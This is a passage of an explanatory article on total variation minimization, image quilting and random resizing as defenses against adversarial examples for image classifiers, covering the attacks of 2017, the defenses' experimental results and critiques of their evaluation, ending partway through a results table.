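# Total Variation Minimization, Image Quilting and Random Resizing as Defenses Against Adversarial Examples

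## Adversarial examples and how defenses were tested before late 2017

Total variation minimization, image quilting and random resizing alter a picture just before a neural network classifies it. They are meant to protect the network from adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly to make the network misclassify them. Two papers proposed these defenses in November 2017. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first two, and *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the third, together with random padding. Three months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of both papers' defenses to 0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The way attacks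 worked at the time, and the way researchers tested against them, had a lot to do with why the defenses were expected to hold and why they failed so quickly.

### Classifiers, gradients and small changes

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class from an image's pixel values. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Guo and colleagues used, has 150,528 of these values, three per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the most probable class.

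Training relies on a loss function, $\ell(x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. With the weights held fixed, the same procedure computes the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 150,528 numbers increases. These rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x \ell(x, y)$. An attacker can use it to find small changes to the image that make the network wrong.

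Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would change its label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right when they added random noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen by the search, reduced accuracy to 0%.

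Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to much of a neural network behaving almost linearly, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, a shift of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the total moves by more than 10, although each number changes by less than one percent of its range. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so the effects mostly cancel. With a shift of 0.007, they made the network GoogLeNet label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, though it had labeled the original correctly.

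### Measuring the size of a change

An attack needs a limit, since without one the attacker could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and mostly write it as $\epsilon$. Two measures dominate:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The L-infinity size of a change to an image is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 size is the Euclidean distance over the whole image. Suppose an image has four gray pixels, each with the value 0.5. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.03, the L-infinity size is 0.03 and the L2 size is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel by 0.06, the L2 size is still 0.06 but the L-infinity size doubles to 0.06. On real images, the most common L-infinity limit in this literature is 0.031,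 or 8/256, so a pixel value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Guo and colleagues report a third figure, the normalized L2-dissimilarity, which divides the L2 size of the change by the L2 size of the image and averages over all $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\|x_n - x'_n\|_2}{\|x_n\|_2}$$

The toy image has an L2 size of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2} = 1$, so either of the two changes above scores 0.06. Guo and colleagues used the same strength to compare their defenses with each other and with earlier work. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already divided by the image's L2 size in the same way, and its attack fooled GoogLeNet with an average change of 0.0019. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.06 is roughly thirty times what a careful attack needs against an undefended model. Athalye and colleagues normalize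 L2 by the number of pixels, so their limit of 0.005 is not on the same scale as the 0.06 of Guo and colleagues.

None of these measures accurately models human vision. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but used the measures because other researchers did.

### The attacks of the day

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

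$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big)$$

This costs a single run of backpropagation, and it is crude, because the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the loss some distance away. The obvious repair is to take many small steps and look again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with the update

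$$x^{(m+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(m)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(m)}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x^{(0)} = x$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the budget. They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at every step, and for a budget of 16 they took 20 steps. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Guo and colleagues print it without the pull-back: they fix ten steps and make each step larger to get a stronger attack, which is one reason they need a separate measure of strength.

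In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that applies the same update from a random starting point inside the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

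The two remaining attacks in the 2017 papers look for a small L2 change instead of changing pixels up to a fixed L-infinity limit. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W, or CW-L2) uses a general-purpose optimizer to minimize the sum of the squared L2 size of the change and a penalty that stays positive until a wrong class has the highest logit.

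### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder. The difference matters on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet because, as they point out, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. For a defense, resisting untargeted attacks is a stronger claim than resisting only targeted ones. Guo and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks.

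Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. A white-box attacker knows the network, including its weights, and, as Athalye and colleagues define the term, also knows the defense. If the defense is random, this attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the draw that a particular image will get. A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's parameters. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the model's outputs, and others cannot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call these two settings black box with probing and black box without probing in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

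Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that an image made to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different design and different training data. An attacker can therefore build an example on their own network and use it against the target. The success rate ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred easily, while targeted ones almost never kept their chosen label unless the attacker had built them against several networks at once.

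"Gray-box" lies between these two, but its meaning varies between papers. Guo and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters but does not know that a defense is in place. In the defense paper *MagNet* (2017), it means nearly the reverse, an attacker who knows everything about the defense except its parameters. In the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), the gray-box attacker has limited knowledge of the model, for instance only its training data. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box" for an attacker who does not know about the defense. The terms in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) are better because they grade attackers as having zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the defense. On that scale, the gray-box attacker of Guo and colleagues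 has zero or almost zero knowledge, so it is a fairly weak test of a defense.

### How a defense earned its numbers

Researchers usually tested a defense by running published attacks against the defended network and reporting robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly. This figure is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, because a better attack could lower it.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. They also found that examples built to fool an ordinary network with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, and they asked designers of new defenses to test against both stronger attacks and these transferred examples. Kurakin and colleagues argued more generally that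 testing a defense on attacks its proposers prepared ahead of time is not enough, because real attackers will do something the proposers did not think of. Most evaluations lacked an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defense.

The main alternative to altering the image was to alter the network. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did it with FGSM on MNIST, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a contest over the network's weights $\theta$:

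$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst change $\delta$ within the budget, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss that change causes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they ran. Athalye and colleagues later attacked it too and measured 47%, consistent with the original result.

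Adversarial training was still unattractive for many purposes. The trained networks classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly, the protection tended not to extend to kinds of changes absent from training, and Athalye and colleagues note that others had found the method difficult at ImageNet scale. A preprocessing step that took little computation and worked with an existing network would be far more convenient, if it worked.

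### Why altering the image looked promising

There was some evidence that transforming an adversarial image could restore its correct classification. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs. On one set, made with an iterative attack that targeted the least likely class, the network classified none of the original digital images correctly but 69.6% of the photographs, compared with 76.5% for photographs of clean images. They defined the destruction rate as the share of adversarial images that are classified correctly after a transformation, and also measured it for simpler changes. Adjusting brightness or contrast had little effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression had destruction rates of up to 80–90% for iterative attacks, but never 100%.

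Printing weakened the single-step attack much less than the iterative ones. Accuracy on FGSM images with a budget of 16 was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% after. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attributed the difference to iterative attacks exploiting subtler changes, and Xie and colleagues similarly reasoned that such changes overfit the particular network. A perturbation that depends on precise changes to thousands of pixels should not survive much rearranging. But these attackers had not tried to make their perturbations survive it, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio expected an attack that modeled the camera to do better.

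Earlier preprocessing defenses, such as JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction (storing each pixel with fewer possible values), had failed against attackers who knew about them. Guo and colleagues thought a transformation's success depended mainly on whether the attacker could build it into the attack. For example, an attacker can backpropagate through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, and use the gradient of the filter and network together to design a change that accounts for both. They proposed using a transformation that has no usable gradient and makes random choices, so that the attacker would have to find one change that works for every version of the image the defense might produce.

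## November 2017: total variation minimization and image quilting

Guo and colleagues, working at Facebook AI Research, wanted a defense that satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They argued that defenses built into the network fail this standard because they prepare it for one kind of attack, and the attacker can choose another. So they left the network's design unchanged and transformed the image instead. Their classifier computes $h(g(x))$, where $h$ is the network, $x$ is the image, and the transformation $g$ should remove the perturbation while keeping enough of the image to recognize.

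Three of the five transformations they tried were simple. Bit-depth reduction stored each color value in 3 bits, which leaves eight levels. JPEG compression used quality 75 out of 100. For cropping, they cut 30 random 90 by 90 pixel crops from the 224 by 224 image, enlarged each to full size and averaged the network's 30 predictions. Total variation minimization (TVM) and image quilting are more drastic, since both discard much or all of the input and build a new image.

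### Total variation minimization

Total variation measures how much neighboring pixels differ, summed over a whole image. It is low for a clear sky and high for grainy noise, so Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed in 1992 to clean up a noisy image by searching for a similar one with less total variation. Guo and colleagues added a random step before this search.

For every pixel position and each of the three color channels, the defense draws a number $X(i,j,k)$ that is 1 or 0 with equal probability. It keeps the value where $X=1$ and throws it away where $X=0$. Guo and colleagues speak of selecting a small set of pixels, but at their dropout rate of $p=0.5$ about 75,000 of the 150,528 values survive. The defense then looks for the image $z$ that minimizes

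$$\| X \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}} \cdot \mathrm{TV}_2(z)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming image and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the first term measures disagreement with the kept values only. The second term is the total variation, with a weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}$ of 0.03:

$$\mathrm{TV}_2(z) = \sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{i}\|z(i,:,k)-z(i-1,:,k)\|_2 + \sum_{j}\|z(:,j,k)-z(:,j-1,k)\|_2\Big]$$

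Total variation adds up the Euclidean distances between adjacent rows and between adjacent columns in each color channel.

The formula in the paper has $(1-X)$ where the one above has $X$. Because the paper's text uses $X=1$ to mark a kept pixel, the printed formula would compare $z$ with the discarded values. The code that Guo and colleagues released compares $z$ with the kept values, so the $(1-X)$ is almost certainly a slip. It makes no practical difference, because at $p=0.5$ the kept set and the discarded set have the same distribution.

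A single row of five gray pixels is enough to see what the method does. Take the values 0.50, 0.53, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90. The left part is a dark area where an attacker has raised the second pixel by 0.03, and the jump to 0.90 is a real edge. In one row, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbors, here 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.46. Suppose for now that the defense drops nothing, and use the squared error to keep the arithmetic simple:

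$$\min_z \; \sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_i-x_i)^2 + 0.03\sum_{i=1}^{4}|z_{i+1}-z_i|$$

Suppose the solution has one value $a$ for the first three pixels and a higher value $b$ for the last two. The objective is then $2(a-0.50)^2+(a-0.53)^2+2(b-0.90)^2+0.03(b-a)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $6a = 3.09$, so $a=0.515$. For $b$ it gives $4b=3.57$, so $b=0.8925$. The row becomes (0.515, 0.515, 0.515, 0.8925, 0.8925), with an objective of 0.0121, compared with 0.0138 for the original row. The problem is convex and this row meets the conditions for a minimum, so no other row has a lower objective.

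The bump disappears because its height counts twice toward the total variation, once on the way up and once on the way down. The edge's height counts only once, whether the pixels climb in one step or gradually, so blurring the edge would not lower the total variation. The method only shrinks the edge a little, from 0.40 to 0.3775.

Some of the bump remains, though. The same calculation on the clean row (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90) gives 0.505 on the left, so the bump still adds 0.01 to each of the three left pixels. Randomly dropping pixels can remove this remainder. If the defense drops the second pixel, the left side is fitted only to the first and third, and its value becomes 0.5075. The second pixel takes the same value, since any other would add variation. The clean row with that pixel dropped also gives 0.5075, so no trace of the bump remains.

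A wider change survives the smoothing better. If the attacker raises all three dark pixels by 0.03, the left side comes out at 0.535, which is 0.03 above the clean result, and dropping one or two of the three pixels leaves that gap the same. The case for TVM therefore depends on adversarial perturbations being small and localized, which is how Guo and colleagues describe them. That description was fair for perturbations made against undefended networks, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing has no reason to make perturbations that fit it.

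The example uses the squared error for simplicity. The paper's objective uses the norm without the square, which at a weight of 0.03 would leave a row this short unchanged. The released code minimizes half the squared error plus 0.03 times the total variation. This smooths twice as strongly as the example and would turn the row into (0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.885, 0.885).

Finding the minimum for a whole photograph takes more than setting two derivatives to zero, because absolute differences have a kink at zero and every pixel is tied to its neighbors. Guo and colleagues used the split Bregman method. In lecture slides, Goldstein, who developed it with Osher, breaks it into three steps that the computer repeats. Write $\Phi(u)$ for the differences between neighboring pixels of the current image $u$, and $H(u)$ for the error term. The trick is to give the differences their own variables $d$, and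 to use a running correction $b$ to pull $d$ and $\Phi(u)$ back together:

$$u \leftarrow \arg\min_u \; H(u)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d-\Phi(u)-b\|_2^2$$
$$d \leftarrow \mathrm{shrink}\big(\Phi(u)+b,\; 1/\lambda\big)$$
$$b \leftarrow b+\Phi(u)-d$$

The $\lambda$ here is a solver setting, separate from the weight of 0.03. The first step no longer contains a kink, so ordinary methods can solve it. The shrink operation in the second step moves each difference toward zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. This removes small bumps but keeps large edges.

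In the released code, the first step sweeps over the image ten times per round and replaces each value with a weighted average. For a kept value away from the border, the observed value has weight 1 and each of its four neighbors has weight 2, with corrections from $d$ and $b$. The solver fills in a dropped value from its neighbors alone. It stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the image has almost stopped changing.

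### Image quilting

Quilting comes from computer graphics. *Image Quilting for Texture Synthesis and Transfer* (Efros and Freeman, 2001) describes how to grow a large area of texture, such as rice grains, from a small sample. The method lays down square blocks from the sample row by row, each overlapping the ones before it. At every position, it picks at random from the blocks that nearly match the existing image in the overlap. A straight border between two blocks would still be visible, so the method cuts a ragged one through the places where the blocks agree best.

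To find that cut between two blocks side by side, they computed the squared difference $e_{i,j}$ at every pixel of the overlap and worked down the rows, adding to each pixel the cheapest total it could connect to in the row above:

$$E_{i,j} = e_{i,j} + \min(E_{i-1,j-1},\, E_{i-1,j},\, E_{i-1,j+1})$$

Suppose the overlap is two pixels wide and three high, with errors of 0.04 and 0.01 in the top row, 0.01 and 0.09 in the middle, and 0.00 and 0.04 at the bottom. The lowest total error of a seam reaching each pixel is 0.02 and 0.10 in the middle row, and 0.02 and 0.06 in the bottom row. The seam with the least error therefore ends at the bottom left, with a total of 0.02. Tracing it back leads to the middle left pixel and then the top right one.

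Guo and colleagues kept the stitching idea but chose the patches differently. They built a database of a million random 5 by 5 pixel patches from clean ImageNet training images. To clean an incoming image, the defense cuts it into overlapping 5 by 5 patches and finds, for each one, the $K$ database patches with the closest pixel values. It then replaces the original patch with one of the $K$, picked at random.

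The defense joined the patches with minimum graph cuts, which serve the same purpose as the seam of Efros and Freeman. Each pixel becomes a node, and each link between neighboring pixels gets a weight based on the color difference that a seam there would expose. The algorithm then searches for the set of links with the lowest total weight that separates the old patch from the new one.

In Guo and colleagues' code, neighboring patches overlap by two pixels, so a new patch starts every three pixels and a 224 by 224 image needs 73 × 73 = 5,329 patches. Searching a million candidates for each patch would be slow, so the code compresses every patch from 75 numbers to 64 and uses Faiss, a library for fast approximate search.

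Image quilting is appealing because every pixel in the rebuilt image comes from a clean photograph. An attacker can still influence the result, because the search compares the database with the perturbed image, and a perturbation can change which clean patches it returns. How often this happens depends on how finely the database covers the space of possible patches. A million points in 75 dimensions lie far apart, so a small perturbation will often leave the nearest one the same. The wide spacing also affects clean images, because the nearest patch may not be a close match, and quilted photographs look rough.

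Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on a photograph attacked with I-FGSM at a normalized L2-dissimilarity of 0.075. TVM removed nearly all of the perturbation from the smooth background but altered the detailed parts of the picture. With quilting, the rebuilt clean and adversarial images seemed to differ less in the detailed parts. The researchers took this as a sign that the two defenses work in different ways, and later combined them.

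### Transforming images for an ordinary network

The experiments used 1.2 million ImageNet images for training and 50,000 for testing. Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network that classifies about 76% of clean test images correctly. They used FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and adjusted each to reach a chosen dissimilarity between the clean and adversarial images.

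For three of the attacks, Guo and colleagues controlled the size of the perturbation by changing the step size. For Carlini-Wagner, they ran the optimizer for 100 steps and then multiplied the finished perturbation by the factor that gave the right size. In the settings they released, that factor is 31.5 for a dissimilarity of about 0.06 on the ordinary network. This scaling doesn't search for the most damaging perturbation of the larger size, so the Carlini-Wagner results probably make every defense in the paper look stronger than it is.

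In the first experiment, the attacker had the ResNet-50's weights and computed adversarial images for it as if there were no defense. Guo and colleagues then transformed these images and gave them to the same network. With no transformation, the attacks nearly always succeeded, except FGSM, which succeeded 80–90% of the time. With TVM or quilting, the network classified 30–40% of the adversarial images correctly. With predictions averaged over 30 random crops, it classified 40–60% correctly.

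With quilting, the network's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks got stronger, but it was low to begin with because the network was also bad at recognizing quilted versions of clean images. Cropping had an advantage that had little to do with adversarial examples, because standard ResNet-50 training includes random crops but not quilted images.

### Retraining on transformed images

Guo and colleagues therefore trained new ResNet-50s on images transformed by bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, TVM or quilting. This made preprocessing less attractive, since the defense no longer worked with an existing network. They note in their code's documentation that transformations such as quilting are too slow to run during training, so they computed the transformed images beforehand and stored them.

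They tested the new networks on the same adversarial images as before, which they had made for the ordinary ResNet-50. The experiment counts as black-box because the attacker does not have the weights of the classifying network. Every transformation did much better than in the first experiment, and quilting did best against strong attacks. It defended against 80–90% of all four attacks, even at a dissimilarity close to 0.08.

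That figure cannot be an accuracy, because the ordinary network classifies only 76% of clean images correctly. It makes sense as a share of that 76%. In the ensemble experiment described below, a ResNet-50 with image quilting classified between 64.1% and 65.6% of adversarial images correctly at a dissimilarity of 0.06, which is about 85% of 76%.

The gain from retraining could have come from the new networks learning to classify transformed images, from the attacker targeting the wrong weights, or from both, and the experiment does not separate these effects. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction also improved sharply after retraining, but both proved weak once the attacker had the new weights, so much of their improvement must have come from the attacker not having those weights.

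Quilting also involved no randomness in either of these experiments. Guo and colleagues set $K=1$, which means the defense always took the single nearest patch. Quilting's resistance to strong black-box attacks, the most impressive result in the paper up to this point, therefore did not come from choosing patches at random. The remaining experiments used $K=10$. TVM was random in all of the experiments.

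They also combined defenses and tried other network designs, again using adversarial images made for the ordinary ResNet-50 at a dissimilarity of about 0.06. To combine TVM and quilting, they gave the quilting prediction a weight of 0.5 and the predictions for ten TVM reconstructions a weight of 0.05 each, choosing a new random set of pixels for each reconstruction. To add cropping, they averaged the predictions over ten random crops of each transformed image.

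On a ResNet-50, quilting alone classified 70.1% of clean images correctly. All three defenses together classified 72.1% correctly, and their accuracy under attack was 65.3% to 67.1%, one to two points higher than quilting alone. The best results came from using all three defenses with Inception-v4, a larger network, which classified 75.1% of clean images correctly and about 71% under each attack. It was roughly four to five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 under attack, but it was also three points more accurate on clean images. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Inception-v4 may have done better partly because it is a more accurate network to begin with.

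### Attacking the retrained networks

In the last experiments, the attacker had the weights of the retrained networks. One version of the paper calls this setting white-box and describes the attacker as knowing the transformation. In the abstract on the conference website, Guo and colleagues call it gray-box. Gray-box fits TVM and quilting better, because all four attacks need gradients and neither transformation provided any, so knowing about the transformation helped the attacker little.

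Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression held up poorly. Networks with cropping, TVM or quilting classified up to 50% of the adversarial images correctly. At a dissimilarity of 0.06, Guo and colleagues compared these three with ensemble adversarial training, a method that Tramèr and colleagues had published earlier in 2017. It trains a network on FGSM examples that come from several other networks, which makes the examples more varied. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

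| Defense | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Without an attack, cropping lowered accuracy by about 11 points, TVM by about 10 and quilting by about 6, compared with the 76% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The last row comes from a different and more accurate network, so its 80.3% does not show how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. That network is called Inception-v4 in the paper's caption but Inception-ResNet-v2 in its text, and the released settings match the text.

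Ensemble adversarial training did best by a wide margin against FGSM, the attack it had trained on, but performed very poorly against the other three. Its accuracy fell to 1.84% under DeepFool, and Guo and colleagues report that their defenses were 18 to 24 times more robust. Combining cropping, TVM and quilting raised accuracy under DeepFool to 51.51%.

These ratios compare unlike things. An adversarially trained network is the entire defense, so an attacker who has its weights can backpropagate through all of it. An attacker who has the weights of a TVM network can backpropagate through the network but not through the transformation. The 1.84% was measured when the attacker had gradients for the whole defense, while the 34.54% for quilting was measured when the attacker had no gradient for half of it. Athalye and colleagues supplied a substitute for the missing gradient three months later.

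In the TVM row, FGSM did the most damage, although it ought to be the weakest of the four attacks. The more careful attacks left more images correctly classified, up to 48.41% for Carlini-Wagner. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had seen the same pattern in their printed photographs. Here the careful attacks fitted their changes to a network that would never receive the image in that form. A low success rate for such an attack is weak evidence of how well an attack that includes the transformation would do.

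The cropping results also fit poorly with the theory behind the paper. Cropping had the highest accuracy of the three transformations against FGSM, I-FGSM and DeepFool, although an attacker can easily backpropagate through cropping and enlarging. Quilting, by far the hardest to differentiate, had the lowest accuracy against every attack except FGSM.

### The argument for randomness and missing gradients

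Guo and colleagues still maintained that a defense should be random and have no usable gradient, and argued that their two best defenses had both properties. TVM solves a complicated minimization problem whose terms depend on a random draw. Quilting makes a discrete choice of patches from a list, and its graph cuts make that choice even harder to approximate smoothly. They also considered it a weakness of adversarial training that the trained network stays differentiable.

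"Difficult to differentiate" covers two different situations here. In the five-pixel row with its second pixel dropped, the left side of the result is the average of the first and third input pixels plus 0.0075, so if the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.01, the left side rises by 0.005. This small version of TVM therefore has a usable gradient for a given random draw. On a photograph, the attacker would have to compute the gradient through up to 100 rounds of the solver, which is laborious but doesn't mean that no gradient exists.

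Quilting is worse for the attacker because its exact gradient is useless. A small enough change to the input leaves every patch choice the same, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Where a patch choice flips, the output jumps and there is no gradient. An attacker could use the network's own gradient instead, if the quilted image resembles the original closely enough for that gradient to point in a helpful direction. The defense has to preserve much of that resemblance, or the network could not recognize clean images.

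The argument for randomness is that a perturbation has to work on whichever version of an image the network sees, and there are many possible versions. TVM can keep or drop the values of a 224 by 224 image in $2^{150{,}528}$ ways, and quilting with $K=10$ can assemble up to $10^{5{,}329}$ versions of it.

Guo and colleagues thought their results suggested that randomness was particularly important, and they expected TVM and quilting to be stronger than fixed procedures such as JPEG compression or ordinary denoising. The results fit that reading, since cropping, TVM and quilting with $K=10$ are all random and held up reasonably well, while JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are not random and did badly. But the two groups differ in many other ways, especially in how much of the image they alter. No experiment tested the effect of randomness directly by comparing quilting at $K=1$ and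 $K=10$ with everything else held fixed.

The number of possible reconstructions matters less than how differently the network responds to them. If a perturbation that fools the network on one reconstruction also fools it on most others, the attacker can ignore the randomness or average over a handful of draws. Guo and colleagues argued that one perturbation for many images is harder to find, and cited work on universal perturbations in support. In that work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others mainly showed that such perturbations exist, and that a single small one can fool a network on most natural photographs. Reconstructions of one photograph have far more in common than unrelated photographs do.

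## November 2017: random resizing and padding, and the NIPS defense competition

Xie and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, published their defense in the same month as Guo and colleagues published theirs. It also makes new random choices for every image, but it is much simpler, and it doesn't hide the gradient, because an attacker can easily backpropagate through resizing and padding. Any protection therefore has to come from the attacker not knowing how an image will be resized and padded.

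### Two random steps and 12,528 patterns

The networks in the experiments normally take images of 299 by 299 pixels. The defense picks a random whole number $r$ from 299 to 330 and resizes the image to $r$ by $r$. It then places the result at a random position on a 331 by 331 canvas of zeros, and the network classifies the whole canvas.

If the draw is $r=310$, a pixel in column 100 of the original ends up near column 104 of the enlarged image. The canvas has 21 spare columns, so the left margin can be 0 to 21 pixels wide, and the pixel lands between columns 104 and 125. Its row changes in the same way, with a separate draw for the top margin.

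An image with side $r$ leaves $331-r$ spare pixels in each direction, which gives $332-r$ possible left margins and as many top margins. The number of positions is therefore $(332-r)^2$, or 1,089 for the smallest size and 4 for the largest. Adding up all 32 sizes gives the total that Xie and colleagues report:

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=\sum_{k=2}^{33}k^2=\frac{33\cdot 34\cdot 67}{6}-1=12{,}528$$

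These patterns are not equally likely. If the defense draws the size first and every size has the same chance, each of the four patterns at $r=330$ comes up on average once in 128 draws, and each of the 1,089 patterns at $r=299$ once in about 35,000. The ten largest sizes have only 505 patterns but account for nearly a third of the draws. The patterns also look alike, because each shows the whole picture, enlarged by at most about a tenth and shifted by at most 32 pixels.

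The defense needs no retraining because these networks apply the same filters across the whole image and can take a slightly larger one. In their slides, Xie and colleagues add that a network trained on a dataset as large as ImageNet already tolerates some rescaling and padding. Avoiding retraining is a practical advantage over the defenses of Guo and colleagues, who trained a new network for TVM and another for quilting.

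### The cost on clean images

Xie and colleagues tested four networks: Inception-v3, a 101-layer ResNet, Inception-ResNet-v2, and a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. They chose 5,000 ImageNet images that all four classified correctly, so accuracy without the defense was 100%. Resizing and padding lowered it by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, to 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for the ResNet, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 99.2% for the adversarially trained version.

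These losses aren't directly comparable to the 6 to 11 points lost with the transformations of Guo and colleagues, who measured accuracy on all test images. The test set here contained only images that the networks already classified correctly, so it excluded harder images, and the defense could add mistakes but not correct any. Still, the defense clearly reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly.

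Xie and colleagues also tried random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast. These reduced accuracy on clean images even less, keeping it at 99.4% or higher, but they protected the networks much less. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had likewise found that changes in brightness and contrast rarely undo an adversarial perturbation. Unlike these color adjustments, resizing and padding move nearly every pixel.

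### Three attackers

Xie and colleagues used FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack in their experiments, with FGSM budgets of 2, 5 and 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Three attackers used these methods. All three had the network's weights, but they differed in how much else they knew.

In the "vanilla" attack, which Guo and colleagues called gray-box, the attacker does not know about the random layers and attacks the network without them. In the "single-pattern" attack, the attacker knows about the layers but prepares for only one pattern, with the original image in the center and 16 zeros on every side. In the "ensemble-pattern" attack, the attacker looks for one perturbation that fools the network on 21 chosen patterns. These come from five sizes (299, 307, 315, 323 and 331), with the image in each corner and in the center of the canvas. At size 331 the image fills the canvas and has only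 one position, so the total is $4 \times 5 + 1 = 21$. The defense never draws 331, so only 20 of the 21 patterns can occur.

The table gives the percentage of images that Inception-v3 classified correctly. The first column of figures is for the undefended network under the vanilla attack, and the others are for the defended network. Xie and colleagues ran the last attack on only 500 of the 5,000 images because it takes far more computation.

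| Attack | No defense | Vanilla | Single pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, budget 5 | 31.1 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
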